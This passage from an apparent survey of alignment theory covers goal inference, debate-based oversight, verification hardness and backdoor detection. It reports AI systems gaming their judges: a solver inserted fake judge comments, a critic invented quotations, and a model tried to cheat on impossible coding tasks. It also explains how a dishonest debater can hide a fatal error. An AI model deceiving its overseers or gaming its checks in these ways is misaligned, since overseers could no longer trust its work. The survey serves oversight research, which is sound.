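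In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person and an assistant build a house in a version of the video game Minecraft, in a space of 11 by 10 by 10 cells. Only the person sees the plan. Both gain a point for each correct placement or removal of a block and lose a point for each incorrect one.

PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, failed at this task. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses about where to put blocks were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. The best of several modified versions built only 7 percent of the house. Laidlaw and colleagues concluded that PPO struggled to learn to predict and act at the same time from such noisy rewards.

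AssistanceZero separates the two. Its neural network has four outputs: a suggested action, an estimate of future reward, a prediction of the plan and a prediction of the person's next action. During training, a tree search uses the predictions to simulate possible sequences of actions, and the network learns to imitate the search. The network predicts the plan by giving a probability for each of ten block types in each of 1,100 cells. This takes 11,000 numbers, so the assistant never has to consider 10⁴⁰⁰ houses one by one.

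Laidlaw and colleagues compared the resulting assistant with two that learned by imitation. All three worked with the same simulated person on houses that had not appeared in training.

| Assistant | Actions the simulated person took | Share of the house the assistant built |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Trained to predict a builder's next actions | 240 | 2.3% |
| Further trained to imitate an expert human assistant | 241 | 2.9% |
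| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% |

Real people also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the assistant that imitated the expert and 4.0 for the expert. Participants were impressed that AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When it built a wall too high and the person removed a block or two, it removed others that were also wrong.

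These results support the avoidance claim for goals of this kind, but the assistant had less to infer than the figure of 10⁴⁰⁰ suggests. The plans came from a dataset of houses, and houses have walls, roofs and symmetry. If the plans had been random arrangements of blocks, watching someone build half of one would have revealed nothing about the rest. The assistant could also be useful without knowing the whole plan, for example by digging out the foundation once the person had marked its outline.

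The experiment also supplied the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say observation can't provide. Laidlaw and colleagues gave five people plans to build from and recorded them, so the researchers knew the goal behind every action and could learn how builders turn plans into behaviour. Nobody has such recordings for goals that people can't write down. The builders also benefited from being understood, so their behaviour is little evidence about agents that hide their goals.

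### Limits on communication and coverage

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, proves lower bounds that might seem to show that goal inference is hard on average. In his model, N agents, some human and some AI, discuss M tasks. Each task has D possible states and an objective that scores each state from 0 to 1. The agents start with different beliefs about which states are likely and update them by exchanging messages. They agree when, for every task, any two agents' expected scores differ by at most ε with probability above 1 − δ.

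For some objectives and initial beliefs, every method of reaching agreement requires the agents to exchange at least about MN² log(1/ε) bits. With ten tasks (M), five agents (N) and ε = 0.01, this is about 1,700 bits, up to a constant factor, which is very little. The amount becomes prohibitive only with an enormous number of tasks or agents, for example if there is a separate objective for every state of a complicated world. Nayebi concludes that people should agree on a small set of values for AI systems instead of trying to encode all of them.

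A stronger bound, of about MN²(Dν + log(1/ε)) bits, also depends on D, the number of states, and ν, which measures how far apart the agents' initial beliefs are. If 100 yes-or-no features describe a task, D is about 10³⁰, and the agents could never exchange that many bits. However, this bound covers only methods in which the agents first construct a shared starting belief in a particular way and no single bit changes the odds by more than a fixed factor.

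These bounds count the bits that agents exchange, so they would hold even if agents had unlimited computing power or P equaled NP. They don't establish average-case hardness, because Nayebi chooses objectives and beliefs that require a lot of communication to reach agreement and doesn't show that typical ones do. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, treats assistance games as a special case. It also cites Aaronson's theorem that two agents who start with the same beliefs can reach approximate agreement in a number of messages that doesn't depend on D. The theorem may help explain why AssistanceZero succeeds despite the enormous number of states, since its training gives it realistic expectations about houses.

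Nayebi's guarantee is much weaker when computing power is limited. For two agents with the same starting beliefs and very loose tolerances, he calculates that the number of steps could have about 19 trillion digits. But this is an upper bound for one method of reaching agreement, so it doesn't show that agreement has to take that long.

Nayebi also proves a lower bound for two agents whose beliefs differ only about a state with probability ν. An agent that learns about the other's beliefs by sampling needs about 1/ν samples to discover the difference. Nayebi infers from this that in large state spaces "reward hacking is globally inevitable", meaning that AI systems will exploit flaws in their objectives somewhere. The theorem doesn't establish that much, because it constructs one bad case for one family of methods. But the need for samples is a real obstacle to inferring goals from behaviour.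 If an AI system's goal differs from the intended one only in one situation in a billion, an observer who watches it in a million situations has a 99.9 percent chance of never seeing the difference.

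## Oversight by debate

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a weaker judge, who may be a person, decides which is right. Training rewards the winner, so each system has a reason to look for flaws in the other's argument that a human observer would miss. This should favour honesty if lies are harder to defend than to expose.

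### How a weak judge can settle a hard question

Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, disagree about the result of a computation with 2¹⁰⁰ steps, which the judge could never run. Alice states what the computer's memory contains halfway through. If her result is false, her account of at least one half must also be false, because two correct halves would give a correct result. Bob picks a half to dispute, Alice states what the memory contains in the middle of that half, and so on. After 100 rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check.

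With perfect play, a polynomial-time judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. The computation can be extremely long, as long as the memory it uses is small enough to write down. PSPACE contains all of NP and probably much more.

The judge also has to read very little, as Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) show in *Debate is efficient with your time*. For a circuit with a million gates, Alice writes down the output of every gate and Bob names a gate whose output is wrong. The judge reads that gate's number, its output and its two inputs, a total of 23 bits.

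These results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power. To win, Bob must pick a false half every time, but he may be unable to recognize one without running the computation. According to *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026), the 2018 proposal already acknowledged that it depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie.

### One false step in a thousand

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that a dishonest debater can often construct an argument with a fatal error that neither side can locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem and illustrated it with formal logic.

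Suppose Alice wants to defend a false claim F. She picks a statement A that, as far as either debater can tell, has a 50 percent chance of being true. She then claims both "A" and "if A, then F". In logic, "if A, then F" is false only when A is true and F is false. Since F is false, the second claim is false exactly when the first is true. So exactly one of the two claims is false, and neither debater knows which.

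Alice can split each claim again using new statements. With the right construction, a true claim splits into two true ones, and a false claim splits into one true and one false. After ten rounds, exactly one of the 1,024 claims is false.

Bob knows F is false, so he knows Alice's argument contains an error, but a random guess has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding it. A judge who checks ten random steps has a 1 percent chance, and would have to check 973 to have a 95 percent chance. An honest argument of the same length looks almost identical. Bob can say only that Alice's has an error somewhere, and a dishonest opponent can say the same about the honest argument.

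In another example, Alice claims that the product of two large random primes is prime. She divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that each range contains none. Both debaters can quickly test that the number isn't prime, but Bob can't find the false claim without factoring the number. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would work, because Bob could explain to the judge that factors are hard to find even when they exist. They worry more about arguments that don't look suspicious.

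Whether obfuscation defeats debate is a question of average-case hardness. Finding a false step is a search problem whose instances are the arguments a trained debater produces. Some possible arguments surely contain errors that nobody can find quickly, so debate's reliability depends on how often training leads the debater to produce them. Training favours such arguments if they win.

In Heuristica, Bob could nearly always find the error with polynomially more time than Alice used, but he has no such guarantee in the worlds where some NP problems are hard on average. Deliberately planting a flaw requires a one-way function, but obfuscation may not, because Alice doesn't have to know where the error is.

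### Physics debates between people

Barnes and Christiano discovered the problem by having people debate physics questions. Prospective judges had to answer five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong, so that the debate questions would be too hard for them to answer unaided.

At first, dishonest debaters won by being evasive or ambiguous, and new rules helped against those tactics. For example, cross-examination lets a debater question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate. The copy has no access to what happened later, so it can't change the meaning of an ambiguous statement to fit later arguments.

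None of the rules stopped obfuscation. A debater could pick a plausible subclaim that was probably true if the debater's answer was right and about 50 percent likely if it was wrong, use it to support the answer, and repeat. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, this worked for every physics question they were studying. Honest arguments were also long: two of them had about 30 parts each when less than half written out. The judge often had to be at least 99 percent sure of a part to favour the honest side.

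The researchers reported no success rates. When a reader asked whether they had shown the dishonest arguments to other experts, the answer was "not systematically". The experiments therefore show that people can construct arguments whose errors their opponents don't find, but they don't measure how hard those errors are to find.

The same reader suggested that the honest debater could start a second debate about whether the argument was obfuscated. The reply was that an expert's suspicion may come from having solved many similar problems, and that such a suspicion is difficult to justify to a judge step by step. Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges can trust an argument only if it is short enough to check or robust enough to remain correct unless it has many errors.

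### Writing out every step

One way to prevent obfuscation is to make Alice write out all T steps of her argument. Bob then names a step that is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Bob can find an error by going through the steps himself, so he needs only slightly more than T steps of computation. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) prove that the honest side wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and that the number of questions for the human judge doesn't grow with T.

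Human answers vary, so a second version of the protocol uses probabilities. Suppose a researcher wants a review of studies on caffeine and learning, and Alice leaves out one study because of a flaw in its methods.

1. Alice states the probability that a person would call the study flawed, say 3/4.
2. Alice and Bob each supply a random number. The two numbers together determine whether the debate treats the study as flawed, so neither side controls the outcome.
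3. Bob either lets the debate continue to the next step or objects, which ends it.
4. If Bob objects, the judge asks people about the study. Alice wins if close to 3/4 of them call it flawed, and otherwise Bob wins.

If Bob never objects, the result of the last step stands. The honest side wins with probability at least 3/5, and repeating the debate raises that probability. The theorem requires that shifting the probabilities of human answers by at most δ shifts the probability of the final result by at most Kδ. The number of human answers needed then grows with K² but not with T. However, the constants are far from practical, since even with K = 1 the published formula gives about 20 million answers to settle one objection.

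The larger limitation is that a person must be able to check the complete argument, given enough time. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this complete argument can be far too long to write out even when the AI system's own reasoning is short. The debaters then have to summarize parts of it and expand only some of them, which makes obfuscation possible again.

### Prover-estimator debate

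In prover-estimator debate, a protocol from 2025, Alice (the prover) makes an argument and Bob (the estimator) assigns probabilities. The protocol lets Bob admit that he doesn't know where the error in Alice's argument is. Its current version appears in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), which corrects a mistake in the main theorem of an earlier preprint.

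1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is "yes".
2. Alice predicts whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A random draw from Bob's probabilities makes each subclaim true or false, which determines whether the original claim is true. Alice gains points if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she predicted, and loses points if it differs in the other direction.
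5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debate continues with that.
6. At the end, a person judges the last claim, and the same scoring rule compares this judgement with Bob's last probability.

Alice also gets a small reward at the start if her answer matches a random draw from Bob's first probability. The later rounds are zero-sum. The stakes rise each round, so an honest Alice who eventually catches Bob in an inconsistency makes up for all her earlier losses.

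In the example with 1,024 steps, Bob gives F a probability of zero. When Alice splits it in two, he says that exactly one part is false and that either is equally likely to be the false one. These probabilities are consistent with F being false, so the split doesn't help Alice. Bob continues in the same way, and after ten splits he gives the remaining step a probability of 1,023/1,024. The step is true that often, so Alice can't gain by predicting which way he is wrong, and Bob has defended the right answer without finding the error.

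Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every strategy Alice might use, Bob has a strategy that requires limited additional computation and keeps the average reward for lying close to zero. If Alice is honest, knows the answer to every subclaim and has a suitably stable argument, she can guarantee herself a positive reward whatever Bob does.

The first guarantee holds only on average over questions from a given distribution, so Bob may still lose on particular questions. The proof also constructs Bob with a procedure that uses the true answers, which nobody has in practice. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but training still has to find one.

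### The stability assumption

An argument is stable if small errors in its subclaims can cause only a small error in its conclusion. Let z be the list of true answers to the subclaims, M(z) the conclusion they imply, and z′ a random list of possibly wrong answers. One split of an argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε > 0,

P(z′ᵢ ≠ zᵢ) ≤ ε for every subclaim i implies P(M(z′) ≠ M(z)) ≤ ρε.

The errors can depend on one another in any way. A small ρ means a more stable argument.

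For example, suppose 200 of 300 studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that most studies do. At least 50 of the 200 would have to be wrong for the conclusion to be false. If each is wrong with probability at most ε, the expected number of wrong studies is at most 200ε, so the probability that 50 or more are wrong is at most 200ε/50, or 4ε. The argument is therefore 4-stable. If each study has at most a 1 percent chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 4 percent chance of being wrong.

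A proof with 1,000 steps that must all be correct is much less stable. If each step has a 0.1 percent chance of being wrong and no two are ever wrong together, the proof always fails, so ρ is 1,000. A dishonest Bob could exploit this by denying a true conclusion while giving each step only a 0.1 percent chance of being wrong, which would leave Alice very little to gain from any one step.

Splitting the proof into halves doesn't solve this. Each split has ρ = 2, but the debate takes about ten rounds, and the guaranteed reward for honesty over d rounds is 1/ρ^(d+1). With ten rounds that is 1/2,048, so distinguishing honesty from lying in training would take thousands of debates. Checking steps at random would work about as well. The protocol has an advantage only when ρ is much smaller than the number of subclaims in each split.

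Ordinary debate relies on a hardness assumption that an honest debater can find the errors a dishonest one produces. Prover-estimator debate removes the incentive to lie without this assumption, but it requires the true answer to have a stable argument. Otherwise, an honest Alice can lose. The claim that real problems avoid hard instances then depends on whether true answers have stable arguments, rather than on how hard it is to find errors in false ones. Many scientific conclusions rest on several pieces of evidence and may have stable arguments, but most mathematical proofs don't. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving proofs to software such as Lean.

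Chen and colleagues find a similar limit with only one AI system. They show how to verify a long computation that relies on human answers if its result stays the same when a small share of those answers is wrong. The verifier can then check a random sample of the answers, about 300 if the tolerable share is 1 percent. Their protocols must also prevent the system from changing its account after it learns which answers the verifier will check. They cite a proof that no efficient method of this kind works in general for computations that depend on every answer.

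### Experiments with trained debaters and human judges

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two copies of a one-billion-parameter language model as prover and estimator on questions about long texts. The models exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled on uninformative answers. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the theory's ideal strategies and the ones training finds, and argue that the small scale isn't the only cause. However, their evidence comes from a model far weaker than current ones.

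Simpler debates have worked better. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model to solve competition-style math problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge, for example by inserting fake comments from the judge, which appeared in about 90 percent of its solutions by 30 percent of the way through training. With a critic that earned points when the judge rejected a solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without the critic and 77.3 percent when training used the correct answers.

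The critic also learned to mislead the judge. Without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length, so Kenton and colleagues limited it to 150 words. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver respond then made the judge more accurate, although both sides still used aggressive persuasion.

Judges may need a minimum level of skill to benefit from debate. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, found that debate beats consultancy, in which one system argues for an assigned answer, only when the judge is above a capability threshold. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which debate was the most successful of four oversight games at a given gap in skill. In that work, success in all four games fell as the gap widened.

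*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested 507 people and several AI models as judges. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known technologies, with three turns of up to 100 words each. The researchers designed the questions so that about half the judges would start with a false belief.

| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after |
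|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41% | 58% |
| People, consultancy | 51% | 49% |
| Groups of people, debate and weighted vote | 46% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85% | 79% |

The decline for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance. People clearly improved, but with only two answers to choose from, 58 percent is not much better than guessing.

Neither Kenton and colleagues nor Carro and colleagues tested obfuscation directly. Their debates were too short to contain an argument with 1,000 steps, so their results provide little evidence about how often capable debaters would produce errors that nobody can locate.

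### Errors in automated alignment research

Some developers hope AI systems will do much of the research on aligning their successors. In May 2026, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argued in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that this could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments, even if none of the systems is trying to deceive anyone.

The argument starts from tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people judge with systematic errors. One such task is deciding how much an experiment on a small test model reveals about a much more capable system. Training on human approval favours errors that reviewers miss, and AI systems may also make mistakes that no human researcher would, such as giving a test file a name that reveals its purpose to the model under test. Later experiments expose such errors in most sciences, but in alignment, developers might first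 discover an error after deploying a dangerous system.

Bowkis and colleagues support this mainly with reasoning and historical examples. They also cite a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 percent of impossible coding tasks, but they acknowledge that many such errors are still relatively easy to catch. This result shows that AI systems produce bad work, but it doesn't show that the work would get past careful reviewers.

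They also worry about how researchers combine results. Suppose ten studies each indicate that a system is safe, and each has a 20 percent chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on one assumption that has a 10 percent chance of being false, that chance could be 10 percent.

In their view, debate may not solve either problem, because existing protocols don't combine correlated evidence well and some subclaims will still require difficult judgements. The July 2026 version of prover-estimator debate partly answers the first objection, since Bob gives probabilities for combinations of subclaims and the definition of stability allows correlated errors. But for q subclaims, the bound on the computation Bob needs includes a factor of 2^(3q), which is about a billion when q is ten.

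The second objection is harder to answer. The protocol's guarantees assume that the person who judges the last claim is right, and faster algorithms wouldn't help with errors that nobody recognizes. Bowkis and colleagues propose measuring how often supervisors are wrong by testing oversight methods on tasks that experts can judge but the supervisors can't.

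## Verifying a trained network

An overseer who has a network's weights can try to prove that the network never misbehaves on any permitted input, instead of judging its outputs one at a time. Several recent papers use the hardness of this task to argue that nobody can guarantee alignment. The theorems they cite mostly concern verifying every network of some type, including networks that ordinary training might never produce.

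### Turning a formula into a network

Many neural networks are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), each of which adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published a proof that checking simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) found flaws in the early proofs but no reason to doubt the result, and showed that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with one layer.

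A reduction from SAT shows why. Take the formula

(x or y) and (not x or z) and (not y or not z),

and let the network's inputs be numbers from 0 to 1, where 1 means true and 0 means false. Write [t]₊ for the output of a ReLU whose weighted sum is t. The network computes

1 − [1 − x − y]₊ − [x − z]₊ − [y + z − 1]₊ − d(x) − d(y) − d(z),

where d(t) = t − [2t − 1]₊ is the distance from t to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. When the inputs are all 0 or 1, each of the first three brackets is 1 if its clause is false and 0 if it is true. The d terms penalize values in between. Without them, setting every input to 1/2 would give an output of 1 whether or not the formula was satisfiable.

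The output is therefore 1 exactly on satisfying assignments. The network's output stays at or below 0 on every input exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable, so proving this bound also proves that the formula is unsatisfiable. A random 3SAT formula with 1,000 variables and 4,270 clauses, which is too hard for complete SAT solvers, becomes a network with only 6,270 ReLUs.

### What each theorem covers

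| Question | Systems covered | Inputs covered | Worst-case difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the output exceed a limit? | All ReLU networks | A bounded region | NP-complete |
| Do some u neurons alone reproduce the network's output? | All multilayer perceptrons | One given input | NP-complete |
| Do some u neurons alone reproduce the network's output? | All multilayer perceptrons | Every input | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
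| Does the network accept any text at all? | All transformers of a simplified kind | Texts of any length | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Does the program's behaviour have a given property? | All programs | Every input | Undecidable |

The second and third rows come from *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025). Interpretability researchers try to explain a network's behaviour by finding a circuit, a small set of neurons that produces the behaviour without the rest of the network. Σ₂ᵖ is the class of problems of deciding whether some object, here a circuit, works for every input. It is one level above NP in the polynomial hierarchy, which may help explain why a circuit that matches the network on test examples often fails on other inputs.

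Adolfi and colleagues also show that finding small circuits is still hard in shallow networks, unless the complexity classes FPT and W[1] are equal. The Exponential Time Hypothesis implies that these classes differ, but OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. The refutation removes that support for the result but doesn't show that the classes are equal.

Finding a quasi-minimal circuit is a more modest goal, and it is easy. Such a circuit reproduces the behaviour and contains at least one known neuron whose removal would break it, though other neurons in it may be superfluous. One way to find one is to remove neurons in a fixed order. The full network reproduces the behaviour and the empty one doesn't, so at some point removing a single neuron loses the behaviour. The circuit just before that removal is quasi-minimal. In a network with a million neurons, repeatedly halving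 the search range finds such a point in about 20 tests.

Adolfi and colleagues acknowledge that trained networks might have structure that makes even the hard questions easy, but think the evidence so far counts against this. Search methods often return circuits that don't match the network on new inputs. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that the circuits can also change a lot when researchers paraphrase the examples. But this could happen because a network contains many equally good circuits, or because the methods are poor. Adolfi and colleagues also argue that a well-known search method probably can't solve the hard problems because it runs in polynomial time. That is a good reason to expect it to fail on some networks, but it might still succeed on nearly all trained ones.

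The transformer is the type of network behind most language models. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) studied a simplified version in which each position in a text attends to exactly one other position. They proved that deciding whether such a transformer accepts at least one text takes exponential memory in the worst case, and that deciding whether two of them accept the same texts is equally hard. These results hold even if P equals NP.

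The proof uses a tiling problem, like Levin's, and transformers that encode enormous counters. In one family, transformer size is polynomial in n, but the shortest accepted text has at least 2^(2ⁿ) symbols, or about 10³⁰⁸ when n is 10. Real language models limit the length of their input. If the limit is, say, a million symbols, an accepted text is a proof that a computer can check, so the question is in NP. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for types of transformer that can't encode large counters. They describe the evidence as mixed on whether training can produce such compact transformers.

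### From hardness theorems to claims about alignment

The strongest claims rely on undecidability. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) starts from Rice's theorem, the last row of the table. By this theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. For finite systems, the paper uses a theorem by Boris Trakhtenbrot, which implies that no algorithm can confirm every statement true of all finite structures.

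Gumbau Mezquita grants that checking one fixed, finite system is possible in principle, though intractable in the worst case. But Gumbau Mezquita argues that an AI able to rewrite itself could become any of a vast range of systems, and that no algorithm can always determine from today's certificate whether the AI will still be safe after its next change. This doesn't rule out checking each new version before running it, or accepting only changes that come with a proof of safety. In Gumbau Mezquita's view, such measures sacrifice generality, speed or exactness, but developers may be willing to accept that.

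*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) notes that feed-forward networks always halt, so checking them is decidable, though intractable. It proposes building systems only from parts and operations that preserve a proven property, or running a judge program on each output and blocking the bad ones, though someone still has to define which outputs are bad. Checking becomes undecidable if a network can run without limit. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) shows that a network only four units wide can simulate any computer if it keeps receiving its own output as input.

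In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) accepts that deployed language models have fixed limits and bases the argument about them on NP-hardness. Agarwal concludes that no procedure can be sound (never certifying a misaligned system), complete (never rejecting an aligned one) and fast all at once. If P ≠ NP, NP-hardness supports this conclusion for procedures that must handle every ReLU network.

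Agarwal offers a second argument, meant to hold even if P = NP. In the paper's example, a system receives a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number exceeds a threshold θ. The system counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Systems with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 differ only on inputs between those values, so a verifier who tests other inputs can't tell them apart. But a verifier who can read θ only has to compare it with 0.05, so the argument applies only to verifiers who can run a system but not inspect it. If P = NP, a verifier who could read the weights could check any linear property of a ReLU network over a bounded region in polynomial time, without error.

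*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) considers verification that allows a small error rate. The proof turns a formula with m variables into a policy that acts safely on assignments that make the formula true and unsafely on the rest. If the formula is true under all 2ᵐ assignments, the policy is perfectly safe. Otherwise its error rate is at least 2⁻ᵐ, so deciding whether the error rate is below a threshold smaller than 2⁻ᵐ is as hard as checking that the formula is always true.

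The proof doesn't support the claim in Yao's plain-language summary that this result extends to any practical threshold, such as one error in a million. One in a million is smaller than 2⁻ᵐ only if m is at most 19, and then there are at most 524,288 inputs, which a computer can check one by one. For larger m, testing three million random inputs without finding an error gives 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below one in a million. Sampling is less reliable if the system behaves differently when nobody is testing it, but that problem doesn't come from NP-hardness.

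Yao also argues that robustly safe networks have measure zero, meaning that random weights would have zero probability of producing one. The proof assumes that an arbitrarily small change to the weights can make any safe network unsafe. This is false for a network with a safety margin. For example, if outputs above 0 are dangerous and a network's outputs on a bounded set of inputs are all near −5, then every network with sufficiently similar weights is also safe.

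Another theorem in the paper assumes that only one of the 2^(2ᵐ) possible functions on m inputs is safe. The function that adds two numbers correctly is also one of a huge number of possible functions, but programmers write it without trouble because they don't choose functions at random.

Unlike many such papers, *The Alignment Trap* addresses whether worst-case analysis is appropriate. Yao argues that a capable, misaligned system would search for the rare situations in which safety measures fail, so every deployment becomes a worst case. This is a good reason to distrust an average over ordinary inputs. But the instance a verifier has to solve is the network, and searching for harmful inputs doesn't make the network's weights encode a hard formula. Yao would still need to argue that training, or the system itself, produces weights that are hard to analyse.

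Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites Agarwal, Yao, and Bergsträßer and colleagues, and acknowledges that their worst-case results leave restricted cases open. Großmann considers worst-case analysis appropriate because the paper is about general guarantees, which have to cover rare and difficult cases. This supports a narrower claim than the title makes. No fast procedure can certify every system over open-ended conditions, but developers only have to certify the system they choose to build.

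Großmann's other reason for doubting that approximate alignment is enough is that rare failures add up. Complexity theory can't determine whether a given failure rate is acceptable, because that depends on how bad each failure is and whether it can spread.

### What verifiers can do

Once each ReLU is known to be on or off, a network is a linear function, and linear programming can check it. A network with k ReLUs has up to 2ᵏ on-off patterns, but a verifier rarely needs to try them all. It first calculates a range that contains every value each unit's weighted sum could take. If the range is entirely positive or entirely negative, the unit's state is fixed. If the ranges aren't tight enough to prove the property, the verifier picks a unit whose state isn't fixed, considers the on and off cases separately, and calculates tighter ranges for each.

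The ranges can be much too wide. If x lies between 0 and 1, the simplest method treats the two terms of x − x as unrelated and gives a range from −1 to 1, although x − x is always 0. Agarwal tested this method on a network with two inputs and 32 ReLUs, trained to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square. The method certified regions covering up to 49 percent of the square, but not those covering 64 percent or more.

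Agarwal presents this failure as confirming the impossibility result, but an exact check of this network would be easy. Each ReLU switches on or off along a line, and 32 lines divide a plane into at most 529 pieces. The network is linear on each piece, so checking the corners of each piece is enough. The experiment therefore shows a weakness of the simplest method, not a limit on verification.

Exact methods have worked on larger networks since Katz and colleagues introduced the verifier Reluplex in 2017. They used it on an experimental collision-avoidance system for drones, with 45 networks that each had 5 inputs and 300 ReLUs. Later tools compete in an annual contest, VNN-COMP, which the verifier α,β-CROWN won every year from 2021 to 2024. The contest's benchmarks have included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters.

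VGG-16 is far larger than the network with 6,270 ReLUs that encodes a hard formula, so size is a poor guide to difficulty. Difficulty also depends on the property being checked. For large image classifiers, verifiers usually check whether tiny changes to one image can alter the answer. Such changes leave most ReLUs in the same state, so the verifier has few cases to split. Checking a property over all possible images would leave nearly every ReLU undecided.

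Developers can also make networks easier to verify. In 2018 Sven Gowal and colleagues trained image classifiers to keep the calculated ranges narrow, which made even the simplest method useful, though it reduced accuracy somewhat. This supports the avoidance claim for networks designed to be verified, but it is weaker evidence about networks trained only to perform well.

Current language models are much harder to verify. Bergsträßer and colleagues describe substantial progress on feed-forward networks but consider transformers largely out of reach. Even a fast verifier would need a precise property to check, and nobody has written one for "gives honest advice". Agarwal adds that ensuring the verified region covers the inputs a system will receive can be harder than the verification itself.

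### Learning random networks

In verification, the network's weights are known. A related problem is learning to imitate a network from examples of its inputs and outputs. If an algorithm can do this, an overseer could compare the network's answer on a new input with a prediction based on its usual behaviour. Some networks are hard to imitate, but theorists have been able to study the problem for random networks, though not yet for trained ones.

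In *Most Neural Networks Are Almost Learnable* (2023), Amit Daniely, Nathan Srebro and Gal Vardi proved that an efficient algorithm can learn nearly every network with random weights, for a fixed number of layers and a fixed tolerable error. The result holds for any distribution over input vectors of equal norm. But the exponent in the running time grows as the tolerable error shrinks, so the algorithm may be impractical for an overseer who needs to predict rare behaviour.

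The same researchers found a limit to this in *Computational Complexity of Learning Neural Networks* (2023). They let an adversary choose the weights of a three-layer ReLU network, then added a little random noise to the weights. Learning such networks is still hard, even with Gaussian inputs, if certain simple functions can stretch short random strings into longer ones that look random.

Trained networks fit neither model exactly. Training starts from random weights and changes them in ways that depend on one another, but nobody chooses the resulting network to be hard to learn. The two theorems show that the answer depends on how much of the initial randomness survives training and what structure training adds, but they don't measure either one.

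### A backdoor with a random trigger

A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it behave differently on particular inputs, called triggers. Cryptographers have shown how to hide a backdoor so well that efficient inspection of the model can't reveal it. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives the defender the easier task of deciding whether one input is a trigger. The paper defines this task as a game over a class of functions that output 0 or 1.

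1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from the class.
2. The game draws a trigger at random from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a second function f* from the class. It must give a different answer from f on the trigger, but may differ from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, with equal probability, and must decide which. The defender sees the function's full description and can sample its answers.

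The random trigger is essential. Suppose each function in the class answers 1 on a single input and 0 elsewhere. An attacker who knew the trigger in advance could choose an f that answers 1 on the trigger and an f* that answers 1 on some other input. The defender would then nearly always see a function that answers 0 on the input it is given, whether or not that input is the trigger, and could only guess. If the attacker has to choose f before the trigger is drawn, f almost certainly answers 0 on the trigger, so f* has to answer 1 there, which lets the defender recognize the trigger.

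When computing time is unlimited, a defender can win with probability close to 1 if and only if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the class's VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a function for every possible pattern of answers.

For example, suppose the VC dimension is 1,000 and ε is one in a million. The defender draws about 100,000 random examples and uses them to predict the answer on the input being checked. A known method predicts wrongly on at most about 1 percent of inputs. Since the trigger is random, the prediction is probably right on the trigger too, and so will differ from the backdoored answer. The examples have at most a 10 percent chance of including an answer the attacker changed, and taking a majority vote over repeated attempts with new examples corrects most such cases.

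Christiano and colleagues also consider defenders with limited time.

| Class of functions | Can a fast defender win? | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
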